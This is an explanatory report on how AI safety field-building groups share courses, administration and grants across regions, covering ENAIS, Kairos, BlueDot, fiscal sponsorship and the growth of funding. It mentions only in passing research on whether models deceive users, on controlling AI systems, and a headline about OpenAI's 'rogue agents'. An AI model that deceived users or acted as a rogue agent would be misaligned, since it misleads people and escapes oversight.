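# How AI safety field-building organisations coordinate talent, resources and funding across regions

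## What field-building is and which bodies coordinate it

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to reduce the risks from advanced AI, including the risk that people lose control of it. Field-building enlarges or strengthens that field through courses, student groups, conferences, career advice, shared offices, and grants to people who want to move into it. For example, testing whether a model deceives its users is direct work, while writing a course that introduces future researchers to the subject, or paying their rent while they retrain, is field-building.

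Definitions of field-building differ somewhat in scope. EA Forum's *AI safety field building*, a one-sentence entry on a discussion site, limits the term to improving AI safety "as an intellectual community". 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from a career-advice organisation, includes developing talent and infrastructure generally, with examples ranging from university groups to podcasts and grantmaking. The broader definition fits better because most of the organisations involved spend their time on applications, venues and budgets.

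According to 80,000 Hours, a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand did by 2025. Its guide credits much of that growth to field-building and some to the general surge of interest in AI. The usual argument for field-building is that people can multiply their impact by recruiting others. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, Asya Bergal (2026) gives the example of someone who nearly doubles her lifetime impact by persuading an equally talented friend to spend a career on the problem. Bergal, who makes grants at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest funder of AI safety, acknowledges that the benefit depends on how good the persuader's own work would have been and how easily people change course. 80,000 Hours also acknowledges that field-builders sometimes steer people into worse work than they would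 have found alone, and that some critics think the field has on balance sped up AI.

This system moves people, shared materials and services, and money across borders. People who move need visas and somewhere to live. A curriculum costs almost nothing to copy, but it needs a teacher and may need a translator. Groups can receive services such as mentoring or bookkeeping from another continent. Transfers of money are subject to charity and tax law, which matters a good deal for small groups.

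### Local groups, national organisations and international networks

A local group runs courses and meetings in one city or university, usually led by volunteers or students. Unlike a remote programme, it can bring the same people together in person every week, in their own language. It is also a low-risk way to test local interest, since a failed attempt takes only some evenings of the organisers' time. Its weakness is turnover, because students graduate, and 80,000 Hours warns that university groups fall apart easily without strong organisers.

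A national organisation supports work and groups across one country, often with paid staff. It knows the country's law and politics, and can maintain a relationship with a ministry or a university department for years. Few student groups can do that, and a network with members in twenty countries cannot do it in all of them.

An international network links local groups and national organisations in several countries. It is especially useful where neither exists. It can reply to a lone interested person in a country with no group, pass on materials that organisers elsewhere have tried, and introduce people who would otherwise repeat each other's work.

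National groups do not always grow out of local ones. AI Safety Bulgaria began in 2024 with a few volunteers running online courses for the whole country, and later began to build in-person meetings in Sofia. In France, CeSIA branched out of EffiSciences, which students at four universities had founded as a national organisation.

### Five kinds of coordinating body

Networks of groups mostly share contacts and materials. For example, the directory *In-person AI safety communities* lists the European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS) as a central point that connects researchers and organisers in Europe with nearby events and opportunities. The members remain separate organisations and can ignore the network's advice.

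Programme operators run courses, fellowships or mentorship schemes and take applicants from many places. Kairos, an American organisation, had 309 mentees across 55 countries in the autumn 2025 round of SPAR, its part-time, remote research programme. Mentees could work with mentors in other countries without moving.

Intermediaries take a large grant and pass it on as many small ones. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of funders from a platform for public grant proposals, shows the difference in scale. Grants in Coefficient Giving's public lists for 2025 average about $1.8 million, while the training organisation BlueDot Impact had made 1,276 grants averaging about $7,000 by 1 November 2026. A funder whose staff are used to deciding on million-dollar grants has little time for grants of a few thousand dollars.

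Pooled funds combine money from several donors and use shared evaluators to assess applications and recommend how to spend it. Donors don't have to do the research themselves, and applicants can reach several donors with one form. According to Manifund, the Astralis Foundation pools money from more than a dozen donors in several countries and puts much of it into work in Asia and Europe.

Government networks link AI safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that test advanced AI systems and study their risks. The networks focus on this shared work, and recruiting students is at most a by-product. An institute can also raise money from outside government. Manifund lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several philanthropic funders among the backers of the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million.

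These are roles, and one organisation may play several. BlueDot teaches courses and makes grants. Kairos runs SPAR and also pays for student groups.

### From a donor to a student

If a student joins an AI safety reading group at her university in autumn 2026, the money behind it may well have come originally from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a married couple whose fortune comes from Facebook and who supply most of what Coefficient Giving spends. A team of eleven at Coefficient looks for ways to bring more people into the field, and the couple do not choose reading groups themselves. Bergal, a member of the team, says it gave away over $150 million in 2025.

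Coefficient has since given Kairos $50 million to cover two years, a grant Kairos announced in 2026. Part of it goes to the Pathfinder Fellowship, through which Kairos funds university groups and pairs each organiser with a more experienced one as a mentor. The organiser decides what the group reads and whom to invite. Students are therefore chosen by an organiser whom Kairos selected with Coefficient's funding, though they have probably heard only of the organiser.

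If she stays interested, she may apply to SPAR or to one of the residential workshops that Kairos runs for about thirty people. Later she might ask BlueDot for a career-transition grant, which would support her while she moves into full-time AI safety work. Coefficient is a major funder of BlueDot too. Money from the same fortune may therefore pay for her first meeting, her training and her first months in the field, through organisations that look separate to her.

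### Fiscal sponsorship

A newly formed group in a country new to the field often cannot receive grants. It may be four people with a chat channel but no legal entity or bank account of its own. According to Ashgro's *We help AI safety projects focus on AI safety*, some grantmakers will pay only public charities under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. Setting up such a charity is slow and expensive, and hardly worth it for a project that may last a year.

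Fiscal sponsorship gets round this. Northeastern University School of Law's *Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) defines it as a legal arrangement that lets a project without 501(c)(3) status work under a charity that has it. Convergence Analysis, a research charity that hosts several outside teams, describes the steps in *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*. The project signs an agreement with the sponsor, and the grantmaker pays the sponsor. The sponsor holds the money, issues contracts, pays salaries and expenses, files the returns and checks that the spending serves a charitable purpose. Ashgro, which specialises in AI safety projects, typically charges 5% to 10% of a project's revenue for this, or $2,000 to $4,000 on a $40,000 grant.

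The loss of independence is harder to quantify. Under the American tax criteria described by the accountancy body AICPA & CIMA, a sponsor must keep discretion and control over the funds and use them to further its own exempt purpose. (A charity that only passes money along for someone else is a fiscal agent and has no such control.) A group in Nairobi with a sponsor in California therefore gets help with bookkeeping but no longer has the final say over its budget. A foreign sponsor also doesn't give the group legal status at home, where it may still have to register before it can sign a lease or employ anyone.

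Some funders make grants without a sponsor. Lightcone Commons, a pooled fund that opened in 2026, will support individuals and non-American organisations that lack charitable status, but somebody still has to do the legal work. When the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), an older pooled fund, decided to step down, one of them explained in *Closing the LTFF* (2026) that unusual grants, including those to individuals, had taken disproportionate time and created disproportionate risk for the charity that housed the fund. A sponsor takes on much of that work and risk for the grantmaker.

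### Why the field grew up inside effective altruism

The charity was the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). Its involvement reflects the field's origins in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways to do good. AI safety "grew up inside EA", as one reader wrote in the discussion of Tom Barnes's *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* (2023), whereas global health and animal welfare had their own organisations and donors long before EA. People who wanted to start an AI safety group in those years found student groups, conferences and sympathetic grantmakers already in place within EA, and very little elsewhere. *Closing the LTFF* reports that few other funders were making grants in AI safety in 2017.

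A 2023 survey by Bergal's team of people working, or likely to work, on global catastrophic risks shows this dependence. Asked without prompting for the four strongest influences on their careers, 25% of the 329 respondents named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours, which came out of EA, and 12% named EA's main conferences. Only 2% named MATS, a research mentorship programme specific to AI safety, and another 2% named an online introductory course on the subject. Some of the gap is because both were new at the time. The team was also evaluating its own grants, and it surveyed only people whom the existing routes had brought into this work or nearly had. The figures describe how people entered when EA ran most of the routes into the field, and they can't be used to estimate how many would have entered through others.

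Since then dedicated organisations have taken over one piece after another:

- February 2017: CEA proposes four donor funds in *Introducing the EA Funds* (2017). One of them, for the "long-run future", becomes the LTFF. Its remit is wider than AI, which comes to dominate its grants only later.
- 2019: The Survival and Flourishing Fund starts, with money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.
- 2022: BlueDot Impact begins as a training organisation.
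- Mid-2024: Kairos starts up and takes on a mentoring programme for AI safety student groups that had recently left CEA.
- July 2025: Open Philanthropy closes its funding programme for university groups and passes most of the AI safety groups to Kairos.
- August 2026: EA Funds, the CEA project that ran the LTFF, closes it and opens the Transformative AI Fund.
- September 2026: Coefficient Giving hands its career development and transition grants to BlueDot.

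### Separate or shared infrastructure

The practical argument for leaving EA's infrastructure is that its name keeps people out. An organiser who had run both EA and AI safety groups reported in *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* (2023) that AI safety programmes at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology drew about five times as many applications as EA programmes, after similar outreach. The gap was even wider among applicants with relevant backgrounds. Many people who worry about AI have no interest in a general theory of doing good, and the organiser saw no reason to require that interest first. Others don't know that EA events cover AI safety. A reader of Barnes's post had met someone at EA's 2023 London conference who learned that AI safety would be on the programme only when somebody suggested going.

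Some of the pressure to separate AI safety from EA comes from people who care more about EA than about AI. Several of Barnes's readers feared that AI would crowd out EA's other causes, and *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a "tidal wave" of former effective altruists who now identify only as people working on AI safety.

On the other hand, sharing one network costs less, because a second needs its own staff, events and accounts, and it competes for the same scarce organisers. *Why EA community building* uses that last point to defend EA, arguing that if all the best organisers chose one kind of group, the other might cease to exist. Arden Koehler, who directs the web programme at 80,000 Hours, goes further in *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well*. Koehler argues that because nobody yet knows which interventions will help, the field needs people who reason in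 moral terms and change their plans readily, and that EA is fairly good at producing them. Koehler also thinks a new movement built for the purpose would take time and probably fail.

The MIT figures are good evidence only about recruitment. They come from one campus in a year when AI was suddenly in the news, and the organiser admits that early enthusiasm may not last. People replying to the post knew of recruits who had found no safety job and gone to work on making AI more capable. Koehler's argument is about which ideas people should encounter. An independent AI safety course could teach most of them, and Koehler allows that bringing EA's habits of thought into the AI safety community would also be a reasonable strategy. The case for introducing people to AI safety separately from EA therefore looks stronger for student groups and introductory courses than for expensive things such as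 large conferences, where an existing event can add a track.

So far, AI safety field-building has separated from effective altruism (EA) more in names and management than in funding. Kairos is independent of CEA, but Bergal lists CEA and 80,000 Hours among the biggest grantees of her team at Coefficient Giving, alongside MATS and BlueDot. A student can now go through the whole system without joining an EA group, though Coefficient Giving may still fund every stage.

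## Networks that share materials, contacts and administration

Networks with no grants to give mostly help student group organisers by doing some of their administration or telling them who else is working nearby. The founders of the European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS) hoped to give out money as well.

### The European Network for AI Safety

European researchers and field-builders launched ENAIS with an online event on 5 April 2023. They thought AI safety groups on the continent had too little contact with each other. A network covering only Europe could focus on matters such as the EU's AI Act, and its members could easily travel to each other's events within the Schengen area.

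In its launch announcement, ENAIS offered a database of members and a map of European cities with AI safety groups or researchers. It planned to help new communities and coworking spaces get started and help independent researchers find funding and a formal employer. Possible later projects included "community incubation" and regranting, in which an organisation receives a budget and decides which grants to make from it. ENAIS had no funding for any of this yet. Its coordination board consisted of temporary volunteers, who told anyone hoping for a paid post not to quit their job.

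ENAIS went on to run inexpensive services. People join its directory by filling in a form about their interests, and they can choose a public profile or one that only ENAIS coordinators can see. By late 2024 ENAIS also had a newsletter for field-builders and a monthly video call, usually held on the last Tuesday and scheduled for 25 minutes. In 2025 it added Deep Dive, a policy course above introductory level. It has also offered advice to people founding city and national groups.

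In October 2025 the network was looking for a new director because Gergő Gáspár was leaving the post to run EA UK. *ENAIS is looking for an Executive Director* (2025), by gergo and ENAIS, offered remote work for 20 to 25 hours a week at €25 to €40 an hour, on a six-month contract renewable if performance and funding allowed. That comes to roughly €13,000 to €26,000 for the half-year. The director would report to a five-member board, which included Gáspár and had to approve major new programmes and significant expenses. The rest of the team consisted of a head of operations, a policy lead, an operations officer and an operations volunteer. All four also had roles in other field-building projects, two of them at AI Safety Hungary.

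Neither the launch announcement nor the advert identifies a legal entity or gives an annual budget. An entry on an EA opportunities board, *AI Safety Collab Winter 2026*, lists Lightspeed Grants as a backer of ENAIS's main course, but this is weak evidence about the network's finances. ENAIS's forum posts up to about April 2026 do not announce that a director had been hired.

The network was still active later that year, at least in offering courses. In *Applications Open*, AI Safety Collab's course team invited people with some background in the field to a free remote fellowship running from 31 August to 1 November 2026, with five weeks of discussion and four of project work.

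### How AI Safety Collab works

AI Safety Collab is ENAIS's main programme. It lets many local groups teach the same introductory course at the same time while one team handles the administration. It grew out of AIS Stockholm, a local group, according to Gáspár (2025), writing as gergo in *Why not just send people to Bluedot*. For the round in early 2026, ENAIS, Lili and Dennis (2025), in *AI Safety Collab 2026 Winter*, set out the work roughly as follows:

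1. A local organiser signs up the group by 28 December, which takes about 15 minutes.
2. Until 14 January the organiser publicises the application form locally and looks for people who could lead discussions. This takes 2 to 10 hours a week.
3. The central team processes the applications, trains the discussion leaders (called facilitators), arranges the schedule and sets up the online workspace.
4. From 26 January to 1 March, participants have an orientation week and then four weekly discussions in groups of five to ten. The organiser spends 0 to 3 hours a week on the course, depending on whether they lead a group, and can hold local meetups as well.
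5. Afterwards the organiser stays in touch with the keenest participants.

Organisers had more to do in 2025, when the course lasted eight weeks with an optional four-week project. In the spring round, AI Safety Collab asked each organiser to copy an application form, make publicity from templates and supply enough facilitators for their group's members. Groups without enough facilitators could borrow some from the common pool. By summer, supplying facilitators was optional. Organisers could also get free help with online advertising from Amplify, a marketing organisation started by Gáspár, but they usually had to pay for the adverts.

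A central team can train and schedule facilitators, but each discussion still needs someone to lead it. When a reader asked whether facilitators in the winter 2026 round would be paid, ENAIS replied that it could not afford to pay them.

### How many people take part and finish

The most detailed figures come from AIS Collab Germany, whose unfinished public report covers two early rounds and part of a third, much larger one.

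| Round | Applied | Took part | Finished | Share of participants who finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023 | 118 | 63 | 30 | 48% |
| Summer 2024 | 83 | 60 | 38 | 63% |
| Spring 2025 | 372 | 236 | Left blank | Left blank |

In the first two rounds, "took part" means attending at least one session. Of everyone who applied, 25% finished in winter 2023 and 46% in summer 2024. The spring 2025 figure is based on everyone assigned to a group, whether or not they attended. AI Safety Collab quoted the 63% figure when advertising its 2025 rounds, and for winter 2026 it quoted 54% for "recent cohorts". Some of the fall from 63% to 54% may come from the change in who counts as a participant.

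The spring 2025 round had European management but also drew participants from Asia and Africa. London had the most participants (32), followed by Paris, Berlin, Moscow and Bengaluru, and a few people joined from Nigeria, Rwanda, Kyrgyzstan and Kazakhstan. AI Safety Atlas' *AI Safety Courses*, a list kept by the makers of the course textbook, puts the number of countries at more than 30. It also names five groups that have taught the course through AI Safety Collab: AI Safety Hungary, Safe AI London, EA Norway, the Russian-speaking group Paperclip Minimizers and the online AI Safety Global Society.

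The director advert gave the programme's reach as "thousands of participants", which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. Gáspár had counted about 400 by March 2025. The total could have reached thousands by October only if the summer round was many times larger than any before it, or if the figure included applicants or readers.

Evidence about the course's effects is much weaker and comes from two small surveys. About half of the 18 people who answered in winter 2023 said they would not otherwise have engaged with AI safety, as did about a quarter of the eight who answered in summer 2024. In both rounds, about a quarter expressed interest in an AI safety career. AIS Collab Germany recommended asking participants again after three months, which would better test whether that interest lasts.

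### Whether a central team saves work

In *Your group needs all the help it can get*, Gáspár argued for shared administration. Almost every university group runs an introductory course, which takes up most of the organisers' time during term. A central team that has organised the course many times should make fewer mistakes, and local organisers could spend the time saved on their own training or on projects that need someone there in person. He also thought shared administration would help with succession. When a group's leader moves away, the remaining members may not have ten hours a week to run it, but one of them might have time to lead a discussion or two.

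BlueDot Impact had tried this with a few groups and was unconvinced. One of its staff replied to Gáspár that a third party can add more work than it saves, especially on small courses. Groups wanted their own facilitators, rooms, readings or translations, and had to explain each change to the central team. If a facilitator fell ill at short notice, more people had to be told before anyone could find a substitute. BlueDot's software was also too specific to its own courses for others to easily use one part of it. The employee favoured publishing templates and simple tools that groups could use without help, and advised against taking over work that involves dealing with people.

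Gáspár replied that most groups would accept a standard course in return for the help, particularly those that could not otherwise run one. An organiser who had run courses for AI Safety Australia and New Zealand agreed that many more people are willing to lead discussions than to handle logistics. The organiser had found scheduling painful, though it took few hours. They expected country-wide groups to gain most, since their members are scattered and would meet online anyway, and university groups to gain least, because their members can meet on campus.

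AI Safety Collab avoids much of BlueDot's trouble by offering nearly the same course to everyone, but it is less clear whether it reduces the total work. AIS Collab Germany estimated that organisers and facilitators together spent 9 to 10 hours for each person who finished, about the same as in other introductory programmes. Centralising seems to have redistributed the work more than it reduced it in those early rounds. The team has since automated some of the administration, so the hours per finisher may have fallen.

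Gáspár calculated that AI Safety Collab had served its first 400 or so participants for the price of a Zoom subscription, plus perhaps $1,000 of staff time at AI Safety Hungary. On that basis he judged it more cost-effective than BlueDot, though much smaller in impact. His calculation leaves out the volunteers' unpaid time, which accounts for most of the programme's cost and keeps it cheap for funders. At €25 an hour, the bottom of the pay range for ENAIS's director, the 9 to 10 volunteer hours for each person who finished would cost €225 to €250.

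### Local courses and BlueDot's

Groups willing to teach a standard course could instead send their members to BlueDot. Gáspár had often heard this suggestion, including from grantmakers, and thought it discouraged people from starting groups. But in March 2025 BlueDot was accepting only 28% of applicants to its technical alignment course and 47% to its governance course, and someone who missed a deadline might wait months for the next round. Running a course also trains the organiser. Several larger programmes began in local groups, including SPAR, which student groups at Stanford, Berkeley and Georgia Tech originally organised, and BlueDot, which came out of EA Cambridge.

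Gáspár still thought that most people should go to BlueDot unless a nearby group could serve them well. A student group, for example, is a poor fit for a professional in their forties who would have no peers there. BlueDot gave the post a friendly reply, saying it would welcome competitors.

Egg Syntax, a researcher commenting under that name on Gáspár's post, saw little reason to reproduce an existing organisation in another city, since technical AI safety is hardly a local problem, and thought informal groups could meet the social need. Chris Leong, who had run AI Safety Australia and New Zealand and taught for BlueDot, expected local groups to compete best at leading universities and in cities such as London, Washington and Brussels. That seems right for expensive, professionally staffed groups. A volunteer who leads one discussion group through AI Safety Collab doesn't need to meet the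 same standard, because the group uses almost no money that could be spent elsewhere.

### Shared listings and textbooks

People who have not yet found a group can use *In-person AI safety communities*, a directory on AISafety.com, which collects resources for the whole field. Each listing shows what the community does and how active it is, which can save newcomers from writing to groups that no longer meet.

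Keeping such a site current takes paid work. AISafety.com runs on about $100,000 a year from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to its *About us* page. That pays for one full-time employee, one part-time employee and costs such as hosting. More than 30 volunteers help on individual projects, and readers can suggest new entries or corrections. Corrections work best for busy groups with many visitors, because a small group whose only organiser has graduated may have nobody left to report that it has closed.

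ENAIS's member directory is harder to keep current than a list of groups, because people change cities, employers and interests more often than groups change names. At the launch, ENAIS planned to email people already in its database and ask them to update their details. One early visitor complained that the sign-up form was almost unusable on a phone and had wasted ten minutes of work. Even small problems like this can matter, because the directory relies on busy volunteers to fill in the form and update their details later.

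AI Safety Atlas, a free online textbook from the French centre CeSIA, has nine chapters and guides for facilitators. Textbooks also go out of date, but a correction to the online text reaches every reader. A group can use the Atlas without joining a network, and a new organiser can pick it up after the previous one leaves. Groups can also offer their students a certificate carrying CeSIA's name, usually for attending at least 80% of sessions, doing the reading and completing a project.

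AI Safety Atlas' *IMPACT* reports that the Atlas has directly reached more than 1,000 students, including about 100 a year at the École normale supérieure's campuses in and near Paris and 30 to 50 per cohort at the University of British Columbia. Its figure of 7,300 independent readers a year is projected from web traffic and should not be combined with counts of people who took a course. It also reports more than 300 students at AI Safety Collab in the second quarter of 2025, although the Atlas's own course list gives 236 for the record cohort.

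BlueDot went further in 2024, publishing its curricula, exercises and session plans and releasing almost all its software with video tutorials. Its staff doubted that written guides to running a course help much, because people usually don't read them.

### Coordination groups for established organisations

Established policy organisations need to know what the others plan to say more than they need an introductory course. *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026), by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, gives the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model as an example. Dozens of AI safety and governance organisations separately followed the news, decided whether to respond and wrote their responses. By Founders Pledge's account, they duplicated work, missed opportunities and contradicted each other in public.

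Future Matters, a non-profit in Berlin, runs standing groups meant to prevent this. The groups link about 130 organisations working on AI policy and biosecurity in the United States and internationally, so that members can share information and agree on strategy before the next such event. Two of the international groups came from other organisations in the network, which saw the need for them but could not keep them going. Founders Pledge gave Future Matters $301,600 for the work in the first half of 2026, or about $2,300 for each organisation.

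It's a large sum beside the pay ENAIS offered its director, and it shows that coordination costs money even when nobody is distributing grants. However, Founders Pledge was explaining its own grant, and its account includes no example of a joint response by the groups. The handover of the two groups is better evidence. Their previous hosts wanted them to continue but still gave them up, which suggests that coordination is easily displaced by other work when it is nobody's main job.

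### The limits of working without grants

A network that has no grants to give can supply a course or lend a facilitator to a group that already has a willing organiser, but it can't pay for a room or replace the wages an organiser has to earn from a second job.

It also has little power to stop duplication. In the Netherlands, several university groups were running introductory courses independently when they met ENAIS and two advocacy organisations at the *Dutch AI Safety Coordination Forum*. Organisers can learn about the overlap at such a meeting, but each group still decides whether to merge its course with another's. Separate courses may be sensible if students won't travel from Groningen to Delft for a discussion, but preparing the same materials and publicity several times is wasteful.

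Others can also take over the coordinating role. In 2026 an organiser used Manifund to raise money for a European Frontier AI Safety Day, a policy event for about 230 people that was publicised on Safe AI Germany's website. One of its aims was to help people notice duplicated or missing work across Europe, which is close to what ENAIS set out to do in 2023. The appeal named BlueDot and the Global Technology Risk Foundation as supporters and the Foresight Institute as co-host, but did not list ENAIS in either role.

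The Latin American Network for AI Safety (LANAIS) has a similar purpose to ENAIS but spreads its board across countries more deliberately. Its *about* page lists nine board members from Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Ecuador, and two ordinary members in Mexico. Having someone in each country is probably the easiest way for a network to keep its contacts current, although it loses its contact in a country whenever that volunteer leaves.

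A field-builder planning a larger European network from Zürich attributed ENAIS's small size to a lack of funding and weak national organisations. *A Distributed Approach to European AI Safety Coordination*, by the same writer, suggests that CEA succeeds as a network partly because it can distribute money and so start groups where they would be most useful. The amounts need not be large. The Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat, gives each of its student groups $1,000 a year in basic funding, including in countries where the field has no national organisation.

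PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, offers its national groups both administrative help and funding. According to PauseAI's *National Groups*, the international body handles sign-ups and inducts volunteers, and national groups can apply to it for microgrants. It still encourages them to raise their own money, and most are run by volunteers.

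## How large funders pass small grants through intermediaries

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). By September 2026, it was on track to commit over $1 billion that year. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

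Much of the growth has come from very large grants. Most of Coefficient's grants over $20 million for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. It approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving, and its staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems. A student group that needs money for food and a room benefits from this growth only if another organisation divides some of the money into much smaller grants.

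### Coefficient Giving's share of the listed money

Manifund's funder bulletin gives rough totals for thirteen funders as of 1 November 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M |
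| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | $40M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M |
| Four smaller funders together | $7M | $33M |
| Total | $566M | $1,852M |

On these figures, Coefficient supplied about 72% of the listed money in 2025 and will supply about 54% in 2026.

Some money appears in more than one row. Coefficient's grants to BlueDot can appear again when BlueDot passes them on, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. Manifund doesn't expect this to change the overall picture much. The shares also understate how much comes from Dustin Moskovitz's fortune, because he put $29 million into the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round. In plain-text copies of the bulletin, some footnote numbers run into the figures, so Coefficient's 232 grants in 2025 appear as "12322".

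Manifund's figure of $409 million for 2025 comes from the public grant lists of two Coefficient funds, one of which covers catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient's share would be 69% if its own figure of $351 million were used instead.

Much of the fall in 2026 comes from the $250 million that Manifund expects from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Without that money, Coefficient's share would be 62%. In March, Beaty (2026) reported in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* that the foundation had promised $1 billion in grants within a year across all its programmes. By 1 November it had not published a list of its grants for "AI resilience", the programme closest to AI safety, and it offered AI safety groups no way to apply. Small groups' choice of funders has therefore widened less than the 2026 column suggests.

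### Forecasts of new money from AI companies

Much more may be on its way. Nan Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, estimated in May that AI wealth would add about $37 billion a year to intended charitable spending. Ransohoff, who is head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, added up three pools of money:

- The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI was worth about $220 billion, at a company valuation of $850 billion.
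- Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If they own 13% of a company worth $900 billion, that comes to about $90 billion.
- Anthropic's employees, whose donations of shares the company matches, might account for another $60 billion.

That makes $370 billion, and she assumed the donors would want to spend 10% of it a year. If valuations doubled and donors aimed for 15%, the annual figure would be around $100 billion.

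The rate of spending is as uncertain as the share prices. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a discussion from July 2026, the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich pointed out that even rich people have tended to give away only 1% to 1.5% a year. Applied to Ransohoff's $370 billion, that rate gives roughly $4 billion to $6 billion a year. Reich also worried about donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for passing the money to charities. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, was less worried because he understood that these accounts pay out around 20% a year on average. Reich replied that some owners could still leave their accounts untouched for a lifetime. But he thought the forecast might be too low, because donors who expect powerful AI within a few years may want to spend their money before it arrives.

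Berger's forecast of about $40 billion a year assumed that Anthropic and OpenAI would both go public, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Anthropic did so in November 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) valued the co-founders' pledge at $112 billion at the offering price. In March, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* had estimated it at $37.8 billion. Most of the increase came from a rise in the price of shares the co-founders still held. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

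Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety, let alone to field-building. Global health and animal welfare charities are preparing for the same donors. Berger expected some of these donors to defer to organisations such as Coefficient, but "well under 50 percent". Still, 1% of Ransohoff's $37 billion would be $370 million a year, about what Coefficient committed to AI safety in 2025.

New donors will need someone to find projects to fund. In Reich's experience, rich people in Silicon Valley want to give effectively, spend the money in their lifetimes and avoid employing a large staff, but can usually do only two of the three. He thinks they can do all three by giving large sums to an organisation that already has the staff. Coefficient would be an obvious choice, but it is short of staff itself.

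### Why a large funder gives up small grants

Coefficient Giving describes staff time as the main limit on its growth. Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient Giving's AI-focused grantmaking teams. If they gave away $1 billion a year in grants of $7,000, close to BlueDot's average, each person would have to make more than 3,300 grants annually.

Every grant has costs that depend little on its size. Someone has to read the application, check who the applicant is, draw up an agreement, send the money and read the final report. If this takes ten hours at $100 an hour, the $1,000 cost is 12.5% of an $8,000 grant but 0.1% of a $1 million grant. Staff could also have spent those ten hours on a grant a hundred times as large.

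Coefficient has made its own process faster. A typical grant now needs the active approval of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, and Coefficient took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to involve leading mathematicians in AI safety. Simpler approval also makes small grants less work to process, but it doesn't give the grantmaker time to advise hundreds of student organisers.

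In 2024 Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, announced its first handover, in which CEA would take over its funding for EA university groups. One reason it gave was that it had too little time for organisers, in an area that it said took especially high effort to do well. CEA already mentored organisers and held retreats for them, while Open Philanthropy had little contact with them outside the grant process and so knew less about how their groups were doing. Open Philanthropy thought it could run the programme acceptably but doubted that it could ever run it excellently.

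The same announcement ended pay for undergraduates who ran groups part time, including AI safety groups. They had typically received $21 to $27 an hour in the United States. Open Philanthropy thought the stipends were valuable and called the decision difficult. But few other student societies pay their organisers, and it didn't want students who were already explaining unusual ideas to have to defend being paid too. After an edit in January 2025, graduate students in groups outside EA could still receive stipends.

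One reader objected that unpaid work favours students with family money and proposed stipends for those in financial need. Oliver Habryka, who later launched Lightcone Commons, argued that a funder should not choose a less cost-effective grant to look frugal. His argument works only if the stipends were the better use of money. Another reader doubted that they were, because Open Philanthropy had judged the difference between paid and unpaid organisers' contributions to be "substantive, not enormous". The objection about poorer students is harder to answer. A means-tested stipend would have cost less than the old scheme and been easier to explain to newcomers.

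### University groups move to Kairos

AI safety groups stayed with Open Philanthropy for another half-year or so because it had found no clear candidate to take them on. In July 2025 it decided that Kairos was ready. Kairos already ran the Fieldbuilder Support Program, which had mentored organisers at more than 35 universities. Longterm Wiki's *Kairos Project — AI Safety University Group Support* records a grant of $886,285 from Open Philanthropy to Kairos in October 2024 for advising, workshops, residencies and mentorship. Open Philanthropy could therefore see how Kairos worked with organisers before making it responsible for their funding.

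Kairos combined its mentoring with the funding Open Philanthropy had provided and named the result the Pathfinder Fellowship. Kairos said at the launch that the standard for getting in and the amounts available would stay much the same. The current process works like this:

1. Each organiser applies separately, even if several come from the same group. The form takes about an hour and includes written answers and a recording in which applicants answer two short questions. For autumn 2026 the deadline was 28 July, according to Kairos' *Apply for Pathfinder Fall '26!* (2026).
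2. Kairos makes most decisions without a call. It planned to reply by 3 August and gave successful applicants until 6 August to accept.
3. After a kickoff event on 7 August, fellows begin working with a mentor. Kairos' *Pathfinder Fellowship* asks mentors to have at least a year's experience of running a university group in most cases. In the autumn 2025 round they committed to three weekly calls of an hour each and then a call every month or two.
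4. Under the terms announced in 2025, each group receives $500 to start with. Fellows then draft a budget with their mentor's help, and Kairos uses it to set longer-term funding. The money can pay for food, rooms or speakers, and some graduate students can also receive a stipend.

Before the handover, organisers often received group money in their own bank accounts, which complicated their taxes. Groups without a legal entity now use a payment card with a spending limit, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative acts as their fiscal sponsor. Kairos can also track their spending more easily. Experienced organisers who don't want a mentor can apply at any time of year for a separate Pathfinder Support Grant.

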